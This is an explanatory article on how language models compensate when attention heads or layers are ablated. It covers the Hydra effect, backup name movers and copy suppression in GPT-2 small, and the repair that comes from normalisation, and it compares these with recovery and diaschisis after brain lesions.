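# Self-repair after ablation in neural networks compared with lesion compensation in brains

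## What a knockout experiment measures

When an experimenter removes one component of a language model, later components often change what they contribute, and the model's answer suffers much less than the removal would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair. A slower version occurs in people who lose speech or the use of a hand to a stroke. They may regain some of it, although the dead tissue does not return. A stroke can also have the reverse effect, in which areas it did not damage stop working. Few papers compare these effects in artificial networks and brains, but research on both infers a part's function from what fails when the part is lost.

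The patient known as H.M. is the textbook case of inferring a brain region's function from damage to it. Surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, and afterwards he could hardly form new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts how Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred from this that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. Their argument is causal. A brain scan can show that a region is active while somebody remembers something, but not that remembering depends on the region. However, as Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, even if damage to one region is enough to impair a function, damage elsewhere may impair it too, and lesions outside the hippocampus do cause amnesia. H.M.'s case is also less clear than textbooks suggested, because a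 post-mortem examination, summarised by Bell and Bultitude (2018) in *Methods matter*, found spared sections of hippocampus and damage to the white matter, which connects brain areas.

Neuropsychologists strengthen the inference from damage to function by looking for a double dissociation. For example, damage to one area impairs speech but not memory, and damage to another impairs memory but not speech. The first result alone could mean that speech is more fragile and would suffer from damage anywhere. The second result rules out that explanation.

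In machine learning, disabling a component of a network is called ablation or knockout. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on how trained networks compute their answers, uses the two words as synonyms. Engineers mostly run ablations to show that a newly added module is worth including. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) contrasts this practice with one inspired by neuroscience, in which the experimenter disables a component to learn what it does. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues also note the parallel between ablation and the standard methods of neuroscience.

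### How a transformer adds up an answer

Current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Given the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", a good model ranks "baseball" as the most likely next token.

At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream, and most later work has used the same description. The layers affect one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

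Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work independently and in parallel, each copying information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer consists of artificial neurons and processes each position separately. At the end, the model rescales the finished sum and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

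Because the stream is a sum, the logit of any token is a sum too:

logit("baseball") = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + b

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the outputs of the components at the final position, w is the direction in the vector space that raises the score of "baseball", and b is a constant. Each product w·C is one component's contribution to the score. Because the rescaling step divides by the size of the whole vector, the formula is exact only if that divisor is held at the value it had in the run. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the sum of the separate contributions came close to the models' actual score margin, with an average difference of 0.045 nats (the natural unit of logits) in a Qwen model and 0.048 in SmolLM3.

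A later component can write the negative of what an earlier one wrote and so cancel part of it, which researchers call erasure. Elhage and colleagues had already suspected that some heads and neurons clear the stream in this way. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that this is common. They compared the contributions of neighbouring layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposites. In five of seven open model families, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, typically at −0.15 to −0.3, while layers further apart did not. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern. Nothing had been removed from these models, so the next layer may partly cancel a component's contribution even in an intact model.

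### Taking a component out

To ablate a component, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt, replaces the component's output, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The experimenter can't simply delete the output because the later layers require a vector of the usual length. There are three common replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation with its output on some other text. A single resampled output can be unrepresentative, so experimenters draw several; McGrath and colleagues used fifteen alternative prompts. Counterfactual ablation uses the output from a prompt that differs from the original only in the detail under study.

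Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that any substitute deletes the information that the component carried about the prompt, but may also "spoof" the later layers, by making them treat the prompt as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To measure how much the component mattered, an experimenter needs to isolate the effect of the deletion. The choice of substitute distorts some results more than others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same overall pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, with the largest drop in accuracy under counterfactual ablation.

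### Lesions, inactivations and strokes

Animal researchers face a choice similar to the one between substitutes, and it matters at least as much. To make a permanent lesion, they can open the skull and remove tissue by suction, which reliably takes out large areas but also tends to cut fibres that pass through on their way to other regions. Or they can inject a toxin such as ibotenic acid, which overstimulates nerve cells until they die and leaves the passing fibres intact, though it is hard to check how far the toxin has spread. Either way, the animal needs a few days to a few weeks to recover from surgery before testing.

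Inactivation silences a brain area temporarily. The drug muscimol takes full effect in ten to twenty minutes and wears off within hours, though traces can last up to a day. A small cooling loop on the brain's surface can reduce activity in the tissue beneath it. With optogenetics, researchers make chosen cells produce a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch the area off with millisecond precision. Of all these methods, inactivation comes closest to ablation in a neural network, because the silenced part works again for the next trial.

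No inactivation method stops exactly at an anatomical border. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on auditory cortex, describes the resulting trade-off. If researchers silence too much tissue, they attribute the functions of neighbouring areas to the target. If they leave part of the target active, that part may sustain the behaviour, so the area looks unimportant.

Researchers don't choose which tissue a stroke damages. A blocked or burst vessel kills the tissue it supplied, so the damage follows the blood supply and almost never the boundaries between functional areas. Strokes often affect the territory of the middle cerebral artery and seldom the back of the brain. The patients are mostly older and may have other illnesses. Researchers usually test them days, weeks or even years after the stroke, partly out of consideration for people newly in hospital, and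 by then the brain may have reorganised. Bell and Bultitude see an inherent confound in using a permanently damaged brain to study a healthy one.

### Direct effect, total effect and the self-repair formula

An ablation in a network permits two measurements, and self-repair is the gap between them.

A component's **direct effect** is what it adds to the output score with all other components held fixed, which is the single term w·C in the sum above. Its **total effect**, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the output when the experimenter alters the component and lets everything after it respond. McGrath and colleagues formally define both effects by comparing the output before and after an intervention. For the direct effect, the experimenter also resets every other variable to its value in the untouched run.

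A component's total and direct effects can differ greatly. In the seven-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because their output mattered only as input to later layers. The direct effect assigns each piece of the answer to the last component that writes it, even if earlier components supplied the information. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a case in which the heads that bring in the answer contribute little to its score directly. Brains have no close equivalent of the direct effect, because a neurologist cannot hold the rest of a patient's brain at its former activity while one area is missing. A patient's or animal's behavior after a lesion therefore corresponds to the total effect.

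McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a useful component did less harm than its direct effect implied, because later layers partly made up for the loss. They named this response the Hydra effect. They had expected the total effect of ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components. Related work describes backup heads, which take over another head's function when that head is removed.

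Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap into a number:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

In one example, an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token. The experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which usually has no direct effect on that token, so the head's direct effect drops to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up three fifths of the loss.

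Now suppose that removing the same head lowers the logit by 0.8. The formula gives −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3, so the later components lowered the logit by a further 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and leave it out of their study. A negative result does not always mean breakage, though, because some heads lower the correct token's logit. Removing a head with a direct effect of −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, the formula again gives −0.3, but this is repair, because the later components have moved the output back towards its original value.

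The formula does not show what caused the difference it measures. Apart from the rescaling step, self-repair is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and different events can produce the same sum. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one reads this and subtracts 0.7. Removing the early component leaves the later one with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. This counts as 0.7 of self-repair, although no component has taken over the removed one's role. They call this anti-erasure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair generally works this way, with the ablation releasing an opposition already present in the intact model.

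In the extreme case, ablating a component has a total effect of zero, and that number alone can't show why. A later component may always cancel this one's contribution completely before it reaches the output. Or the contribution may normally reach the output, with a backup component fully replacing it after ablation. McGrath and colleagues describe both circuits as toy models.

### Two opposite errors

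A knockout can therefore mislead in two directions.

Compensation makes the removed part seem less important than it was. In a network, self-repair keeps the logit up, so the experimenter underestimates how much the component contributed. Ahmad and colleagues note that the experiment can also misattribute what the component did. In a brain, the patient recovers, and someone who tests her a year later may conclude that the lost tissue had little to do with the ability. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* asks whether a region should still be called "necessary" if the symptoms last only until the surviving circuitry adapts.

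Removing one part can make intact parts elsewhere fail, which makes the removed part look more important than it is. This is called downstream breakage in a neural network and diaschisis in a brain. According to *Diaschisis* (2014), the neurologist Constantin von Monakow coined the second term in 1914 for changes far from the site of a lesion. Healthy tissue falters because an area connected to it is gone. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* describes the effect as a ripple that spreads through the damaged node's connections to distant nodes of the brain's network. An experimenter who sees an ability vanish attributes it to the destroyed tissue, although the circuit for it may be intact elsewhere but not working.

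If later components fail because they need what the removed component supplied, then supplying it was part of that component's job, and the total effect should include the damage. The measurement misleads when they fail for some other reason, such as receiving a signal that never occurred in training. The formula cannot separate these cases. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cautiously treats the result of damaging a model as a controlled stress test, not as a description of what the damaged component normally does.

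A knockout can disrupt some of the remaining components while others compensate, and the measured effect combines both changes. A logit can fall by exactly 0.5 when a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed, even though some later components added 0.3 and others lost 0.3. In a brain, disruption and compensation can also happen one after the other. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, used light to silence the primary visual cortex of mice. The animals' ability to detect faint stimuli collapsed, then recovered while the silencing continued, so the area would have seemed indispensable for the task in an early test and dispensable in a later one.

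Self-repair is comparable to recovery after a brain lesion, and downstream breakage to diaschisis, because each pair can lead to similar errors of inference. The comparison does not imply that the mechanisms match. A language model's weights stay frozen throughout the test, so any compensation by later components happens within a single run. A brain can change over hours to years, and by the time anyone measures the result, both the connections between its cells and the strategies of the person or animal may be different.

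## Knocking out attention heads and layers on a single task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first known case of self-repair in a language model. The researchers were trying to find every attention head that GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers of twelve attention heads, few enough to test one at a time.

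### Naming the indirect object

One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The most likely wrong answer is "John", the subject, since it is the other name in the prompt. The researchers filled fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

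An attention head copies most from the words it attends to, meaning those to which it gives the most weight. Wang and colleagues traced the skill to a circuit of 26 heads, which together find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), bring this information to the last position of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John". Three of those later heads, the name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it towards the output. They are labelled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the layer number first and the head number second, both counted from zero.

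The researchers found the name movers by a method they call path patching. They replaced a head's output in the original run with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along the head's own path to the final logits, and held all other heads at their original outputs. The resulting change in the gap is close to the head's direct effect, except that the MLP layers can still respond. To check what the name movers do, the researchers fed them one name at a time and recorded which tokens' scores rose most. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

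Path patching also identified two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to "Mary" like the name movers but lower its logit, so removing their direct contribution widens the logit gap. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they let the model "hedge", since training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages over prompts that use the same sentence template but mention three unrelated names. This keeps whatever the heads contribute to the grammar of the sentence and removes the information about which name comes next. The gap fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, although a much larger drop would be expected because the name movers write the answer into the output.

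They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model to see which heads were now producing the answer. Several heads that had raised the gap slightly in the intact model were now its main source. The researchers kept the eight with the largest effects that did not already belong to another group and called them backup name movers. They describe the cut-off, an effect of 2%, as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers, attending to "Mary" and copying it. Two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

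Both negative heads now lowered the gap less than before, and 10.7 began to raise it. The drop was only 5% because some heads contributed more to the right answer and others opposed it less. The size of the drop doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The discovery also exposed a weakness in the way researchers check a circuit. The usual test is faithfulness: knock out everything outside the proposed circuit, and see whether what remains still does the task. The 26 heads alone reached 87% of the model's gap. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this test gave no reason to include them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. For any set of heads K in the circuit, the experimenter removes K from the circuit and also from the whole model, and compares the two gaps:

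incompleteness = | gap(circuit without K) − gap(model without K) |

If K is the three name movers, the whole model keeps most of its gap thanks to the backups, while a circuit without them does much worse. The simpler circuit failed this test easily. The full circuit passed it for random choices of K and for whole groups of heads, but a deliberate search for the worst K found sets where circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. Removing one group of heads therefore identifies backups only for that group, and the model may respond quite differently when another combination is removed.

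### Repeating the measurement

Two later studies removed the same three heads from the same model and got different numbers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the gap fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%, about twice the share that Wang and colleagues found. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) used several kinds of prompt and two substitutes.

| Study | Substitute for the three heads' output | Prompts | Change in the gap |
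|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | mean over prompts with three unrelated names | fifteen templates, starting gap 3.56 | falls by 5% |
| Gong and colleagues | zeros | starting gap 2.57 | falls by 0.28 (11%) |
| Erramilli | mean over ordinary prompts of the same template | one template | falls by 0.46 |
| Erramilli | mean over ordinary prompts of the same template | four sentence frames, names in two orders | falls by 0.30 |
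| Erramilli | zeros | four sentence frames, names in two orders | rises by about 0.1 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction from the joint effects that Erramilli gives. Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts. All these studies use the same model weights, so a starting gap of 2.57 instead of 3.56 must reflect different prompts, and changing only the sentence frame and name order moved Erramilli's result from 0.46 to 0.30. The rest comes from what replaces the ablated output. Wang and colleagues tried zeros and found the results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output as a constant, which zeros remove along with the information. In Erramilli's data, the model gets slightly worse or slightly better depending on whether the replacement is zeros or a mean.

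The 5% figure is specific to one set of prompts and one substitute. Across the repetitions, the loss remained small relative to gaps of 2.57 or 3.56. The backups are responsible for much of this, since Gong and colleagues found that removing them together with the name movers does 1.9 times the total damage of the separate removals.

### Copy suppression

One of the two negative heads got a study of its own. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, asked what 10.7, which they write L10H7, does across ordinary text. They found that it mostly does one thing, in three steps:

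1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and" they predict "love" again.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. L10H7 lowers the token's logit, so that other candidates, such as "war", gain.

In a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, the researchers sampled from the 5% of positions where the head made the most difference, and 80% of the samples fitted the three steps. They also calculated from the weights what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. A similar calculation showed that, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attends most strongly to the same token that the model is predicting.

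Finally, they deleted everything the head does except these two operations and found that 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained, as measured by how far the whole distribution of predictions shifts. Measured by the absolute change in the model's error at each position, only 45% remained. By either measure, copy suppression is a large part of what the head does, but not all of it.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream. Because "Mary" also occurs earlier in the prompt, L10H7 attends to it and lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct answer. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so L10H7, working the same way as before, attends to "Mary" less and lowers its logit less.

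McDougall and colleagues tested this link directly. They replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding input from a prompt that had unrelated names. Normally L10H7 attends far more to "Mary" than to "John". After the replacement, the difference in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, the other negative head.

To find out how much of the self-repair comes from this mechanism, they compared each later component's contribution to the gap before and after the name movers' removal. If component c contributes x before and y after, its share of the repair is

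share of c = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only components after the ablated one are a negative head and a backup head. After the ablation, the negative head's contribution to the right answer's score rises from −1.0 to −0.4, and the backup head's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The negative head accounts for 0.6 of the total increase of 1.0, or 60% of the repair, even though it still lowers the right answer's score. In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair.

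Erramilli's measurements also support this account. Removing the two negative heads from the intact model widened the gap by 2.27 on average, a far larger change than removing the name movers produced. When the name movers had already been removed, removing the negative heads widened the gap by only 0.44. The negative heads therefore mainly counteract what the name movers write.

McDougall and colleagues calculated from GPT-2 small's weights how the name movers' output affects where later heads attend, using the 141 names that the model stores as single tokens. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. So in the intact model, the name movers' output turns the backup heads' attention away from "Mary". Without that output, the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

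This explanation of the backups is less complete than the one for the negative heads. If the backups were responding to the prediction "Mary", removing the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary" should activate them. When McDougall and colleagues removed it, most backup heads hardly changed. Something else in the name movers' output controls them, but the researchers could not identify it. Even for L10H7, the part of the signal that points away from the "Mary" direction mattered slightly more than the part along it.

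### The Hydra effect in a larger model

The backup heads in GPT-2 small, already an old model in 2023, might have been peculiar to it. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the same behaviour in a Chinchilla-family model with seven billion parameters, over fifty times as many. The model had to complete facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, in 1,209 prompts from the Counterfact dataset. They ablated a whole attention layer at a time instead of single heads.

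For each prompt, they ran the intact model and recorded how much each layer added directly to the logit of the most likely next token. Then they resample-ablated one attention layer, replacing its output with outputs from fifteen other prompts, and recorded the layers' average contributions again. Information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so any change in the contributions had to come from the layers after the ablated one.

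In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18. Its contribution fell to about zero, and attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. The other attention layers hardly changed. The later MLP layers, many of which had been lowering the logit, now lowered it by less. The researchers named the increase in a later attention layer's contribution after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one head grows and, on average, the ablation still lowers the logit.

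A few examples could be chance, so they ablated each layer on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation, they measured compensation as the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later layers, and compared it with the ablated layer's lost direct effect. For early layers the two were unrelated, since these layers have almost no direct effect to replace. For the middle layers, compensation rose steadily with the size of the loss and restored about 70% of it. Removing a middle layer that contributed 1.0 to the logit would lower the logit by about 0.3.

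The relation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. This percentage measures how predictable the compensation is from prompt to prompt, not the share of the loss that the model recovers. That share is the slope of the line, which was below one at every layer after the thirteenth, so on average the model did not make up for the whole loss at those layers.

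The source of the compensation also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in earlier layers, much of it came from later attention layers. By layer 22, the MLP layers predicted the compensation better than the attention layers did. At layer 23, where compensation was most regular, almost all of it came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less than before.

Because McGrath and colleagues worked with whole attention layers, which contain many heads, they could not tell which heads responded to the ablation or whether the same ones did so on every prompt. They also measured only contributions to the final logit, but layer 20 might also supply information that other layers would have read from layer 18. They note that only ablating several layers at once could settle this.

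### Telling erasure from repair

The MLP layers that relax and the attention layer that grows both keep the output near its original value, which is why the two are easy to confuse. McGrath and colleagues separated them with the two toy models mentioned earlier. Let u be an input and x a component that copies it, so x = u in the intact model. The output y is the sum of x and a later component f:

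y = x + f(x, u)

What must f do so that setting x to zero leaves y unchanged? They give two answers:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise.

With u = 2 the two circuits behave as follows.

| | f, intact | y, intact | f, with x set to 0 | y, with x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ablating x raises f by 2 in both rows, so the self-repair formula gives 2 for both circuits. The only difference is that, before the ablation, f was cancelling x in the first circuit and doing nothing in the second.

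To classify a component, an experimenter therefore has to record its contribution in the intact model. The late MLP layers of the Chinchilla model and the negative heads of GPT-2 small belong with erasure, because they already lowered the answer's logit before the ablation. The backup heads are nearer to repair, since they contributed little before. Neither category fits perfectly. A head that merely stops suppressing an answer should contribute nothing, but the negative head 10.7 began to support "Mary" when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

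In the toy version of self-repair, if the experimenter only halves x, setting it to 1, the rule still makes f equal to 2, and the output rises to 3, above its normal value. Nobody has proposed that real heads switch on so abruptly. The equation is meant to show what happens when x is removed completely, and a complete knockout gives no information about the effects of partial reductions. Using gentler interventions, Ahmad and colleagues classify seven of the ten heads they could reach in the indirect object circuit as counterweights that already oppose the signal in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda had also found apparent repair from the final rescaling step and from single neurons that cancel an earlier head's output.

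### Did dropout cause it?

Self-repair is a strange ability for a network to learn. Nobody ablates a language model in normal use, so the ability to survive ablation looks like a waste of parameters.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, a technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. A network that relies on a single component for an answer does badly whenever dropout zeroes out that component, so training favors spare capacity, which dropout is meant to produce.

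The Chinchilla experiment tested this, because DeepMind had trained that model without dropout or related techniques that skip whole layers at random. The model compensated for missing layers anyway. McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the dropout hypothesis. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to compensate without dropout. It can't show whether dropout made the backup heads of GPT-2 small more numerous or more effective, because it used a different model and a different task. Testing that would require training the same network with and without dropout and knocking out the same kind of heads in both.

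In their work on negative heads, McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2 small. This doesn't show that dropout strengthens copy suppression, because the models also differ in their matrices. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end, while Pythia uses two. A shared matrix tends to make the model predict the current token again, and heads that suppress copying could counteract that tendency. McDougall and colleagues offer this as one of three speculative reasons why such heads form, and point out that it cannot be the full explanation if the heads also appear in models with separate matrices.

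This part of self-repair can be explained without appealing to robustness. L10H7 lowers the model's error on ordinary text, and when McDougall and colleagues removed its direct effect, the model went from slightly overconfident in its predictions to slightly underconfident. That is enough to explain why training would produce the head. The compensation that appears after a name mover is ablated would then be a by-product.

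The growth of a later attention layer is harder to explain this way. McGrath and colleagues suggest it may come from what they call natural dropout. Each training step changes all the weights a little, and some of these changes may accidentally break a component. A network whose other components can make up for the loss would suffer less, so training might favour such a network even if no one adds dropout on purpose. The compensation would then be useful during training but not afterwards. They stress that this is a conjecture, and they did not look for broken components during training. They also mention a rival idea, that compensation results from superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap.

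In a footnote, Wang and colleagues point to a simpler possibility. Training is unlikely to produce two components that do exactly the same thing, but two components with different functions may well look interchangeable to someone who studies only a small part of the model's behavior. The backup heads may do something else on other kinds of text, and overlap with the name movers only when the model has to predict a name.

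### Other prompts, models and tasks

This possibility points to the main limit of a single-task design, which is that the task shapes what a component appears to do. On the indirect object task, head 10.7 works against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues thought it helped the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues later looked at ordinary text and found that the head suppresses copied tokens in general, and the right answer in this task happens to be a copied token. They also ranked heads by how strongly they work against the continuation of repeated random sequences, and 10.7 came first. More knockouts on the indirect object task would not have revealed this general role.

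Small changes to the prompt can make the model do much worse on the same task. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. With both names occurring twice, the gap shrinks from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model prefers the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that mentions John again does no harm. On the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the researchers say their analysis does not cover. They did not test whether the backup heads still compensate on these prompts.

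A result on one network may also depend on how that network was trained. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that a Stanford group trained with one recipe from different random starting points. It exchanges heads' outputs between prompts to find the smallest set of heads sufficient for the indirect object task. At the stricter of two thresholds, GPT-2 small needs four heads, and the Stanford models need two or three. At the looser threshold, the smallest set in GPT-2 small consists of three S-inhibition heads and no name mover, although two of the three name movers and five of the backups were among the candidates. This fits the knockout results, in which the heads that write the answer are easier to replace than the heads that direct their attention. But the difference in numbers among the retrained models means that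 the division of labour in GPT-2 small is one of several that training can produce for the same skill.

Other tasks can give quite different results. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction, the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. After "A B … A", for example, an induction head raises the score of "B". In each of several models, the study ablated the five heads that showed this behaviour most clearly and measured how much of the gain from induction disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% to 63.7%. The study treats the losses in GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%) as extreme cases of compensation. But GPT-2 large has 720 attention heads, five times as many as GPT-2 small, so five heads are a much smaller share of the model, and other induction heads may have produced most of the gain before the ablation. A small loss could therefore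 reflect either compensation or the removal of heads that contributed little, and telling these apart requires comparing the loss with the removed heads' direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues note that their design could not show how often the Hydra effect occurs across the full range of text a model trains on, whether the length of the text matters, or whether the same later heads replace a missing one in different contexts. The correct completion is a fact for all 1,209 of their prompts and a name for all fifteen templates of the indirect object task.

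## Knocking out attention heads across ordinary text

Facts and names are a tiny part of the text a language model processes, so self-repair might have been specific to those prompts. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda looked for it in ordinary text by removing attention heads one at a time from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to seven billion parameters.

### One head at a time

Most of the text came from The Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other writing used to train the Pythia models. At every token, the researchers recorded each head's direct effect on the logit of the next token in the text, and the change in that logit when they resample-ablated the head. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and for GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer for the rest.

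For many heads in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, removing the head lowered the logit by less than its direct effect. But each head makes a substantial difference at only a few positions, so an average over all the text mostly covers tokens where the head contributes almost nothing. The researchers therefore averaged again over only the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of all three model families showed self-repair on these tokens, though the amount differed widely between heads in the same layer. The self-repair was also incomplete, since removing a head still lowered the logit on average.

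Results for single tokens were much noisier. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed clear repair on average, but individual tokens varied widely around that average. The head L20H14 often had a large direct effect, yet the change in the logit was not clearly related to it, which suggests that the model compensates for nearly all of this head's contribution. On some tokens the repair overshot, and the correct token scored higher without the head. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that earlier results were noisy because removing a whole layer is so drastic, but the results for single heads were no less noisy.

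They concluded that a rule such as "late heads recover 70% of their effect" is clearly false, and that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that one rule, already operating before the ablation, explains self-repair. The measurements cover only repair of a head's direct effect. If a head matters because later heads read its output, this method can't show whether anything replaces that output.

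### A division that looks like repair

Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repairing, but heads in the last layer of the Pythia models showed repair too. In these models, the attention layer and the MLP layer at the same depth read the same input and work side by side. Nothing comes between a last-layer head and the unembedding except the final normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by its size. The repair of those heads must therefore come from the division. It works like this:

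1. The ablation takes the head's output out of the residual stream.
2. The stream usually becomes shorter, and the replacement output doesn't restore its length.
3. The normalisation divides by this smaller size.
4. Everything still in the stream, including other components' support for the right token, counts for more.

The second step depends on the components writing in similar directions. A head that strongly supports the right token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest has length 10 and the head adds 1 in exactly that direction, for a total length of 11. The head's output on an unrelated passage may also have length 1, but it will probably point at a right angle to the stream, making the total length only about 10.05.

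Let S be the size that the model divides by in the intact run and S′ the size after the ablation. The new logit is S/S′ times the sum of the old logit and the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, ablation reduces the head's direct effect from 0.5 to zero, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the normalisation has offset more than half of the loss, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

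Such a small change in size matters because it multiplies the whole logit. In these models, a direct effect above 1 is large for a single head, but the logits of two candidate tokens can differ by 10 or more. A ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 by 0.2. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most.

The total contribution of normalisation to self-repair is hard to put into one number. For each token, the researchers subtracted the summed changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers from the self-repair, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They expressed this remainder as a percentage of the head's original direct effect, clipped it to the range 0–100%, and averaged it over the top 2% of tokens. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models.

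Rushing and Nanda cap the percentages because the uncapped averages were too extreme to be meaningful. But capping can also produce a positive average when the true one is zero. If normalisation repaired 100% of the effect on half of the tokens and did equal harm on the other half, the capped average would be 50%. They call the 30% figure directional, and say it could mean that normalisation outweighs the head's entire direct effect on 30% of tokens. In places they also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If all mechanisms together restored 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation alone restored 30%, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

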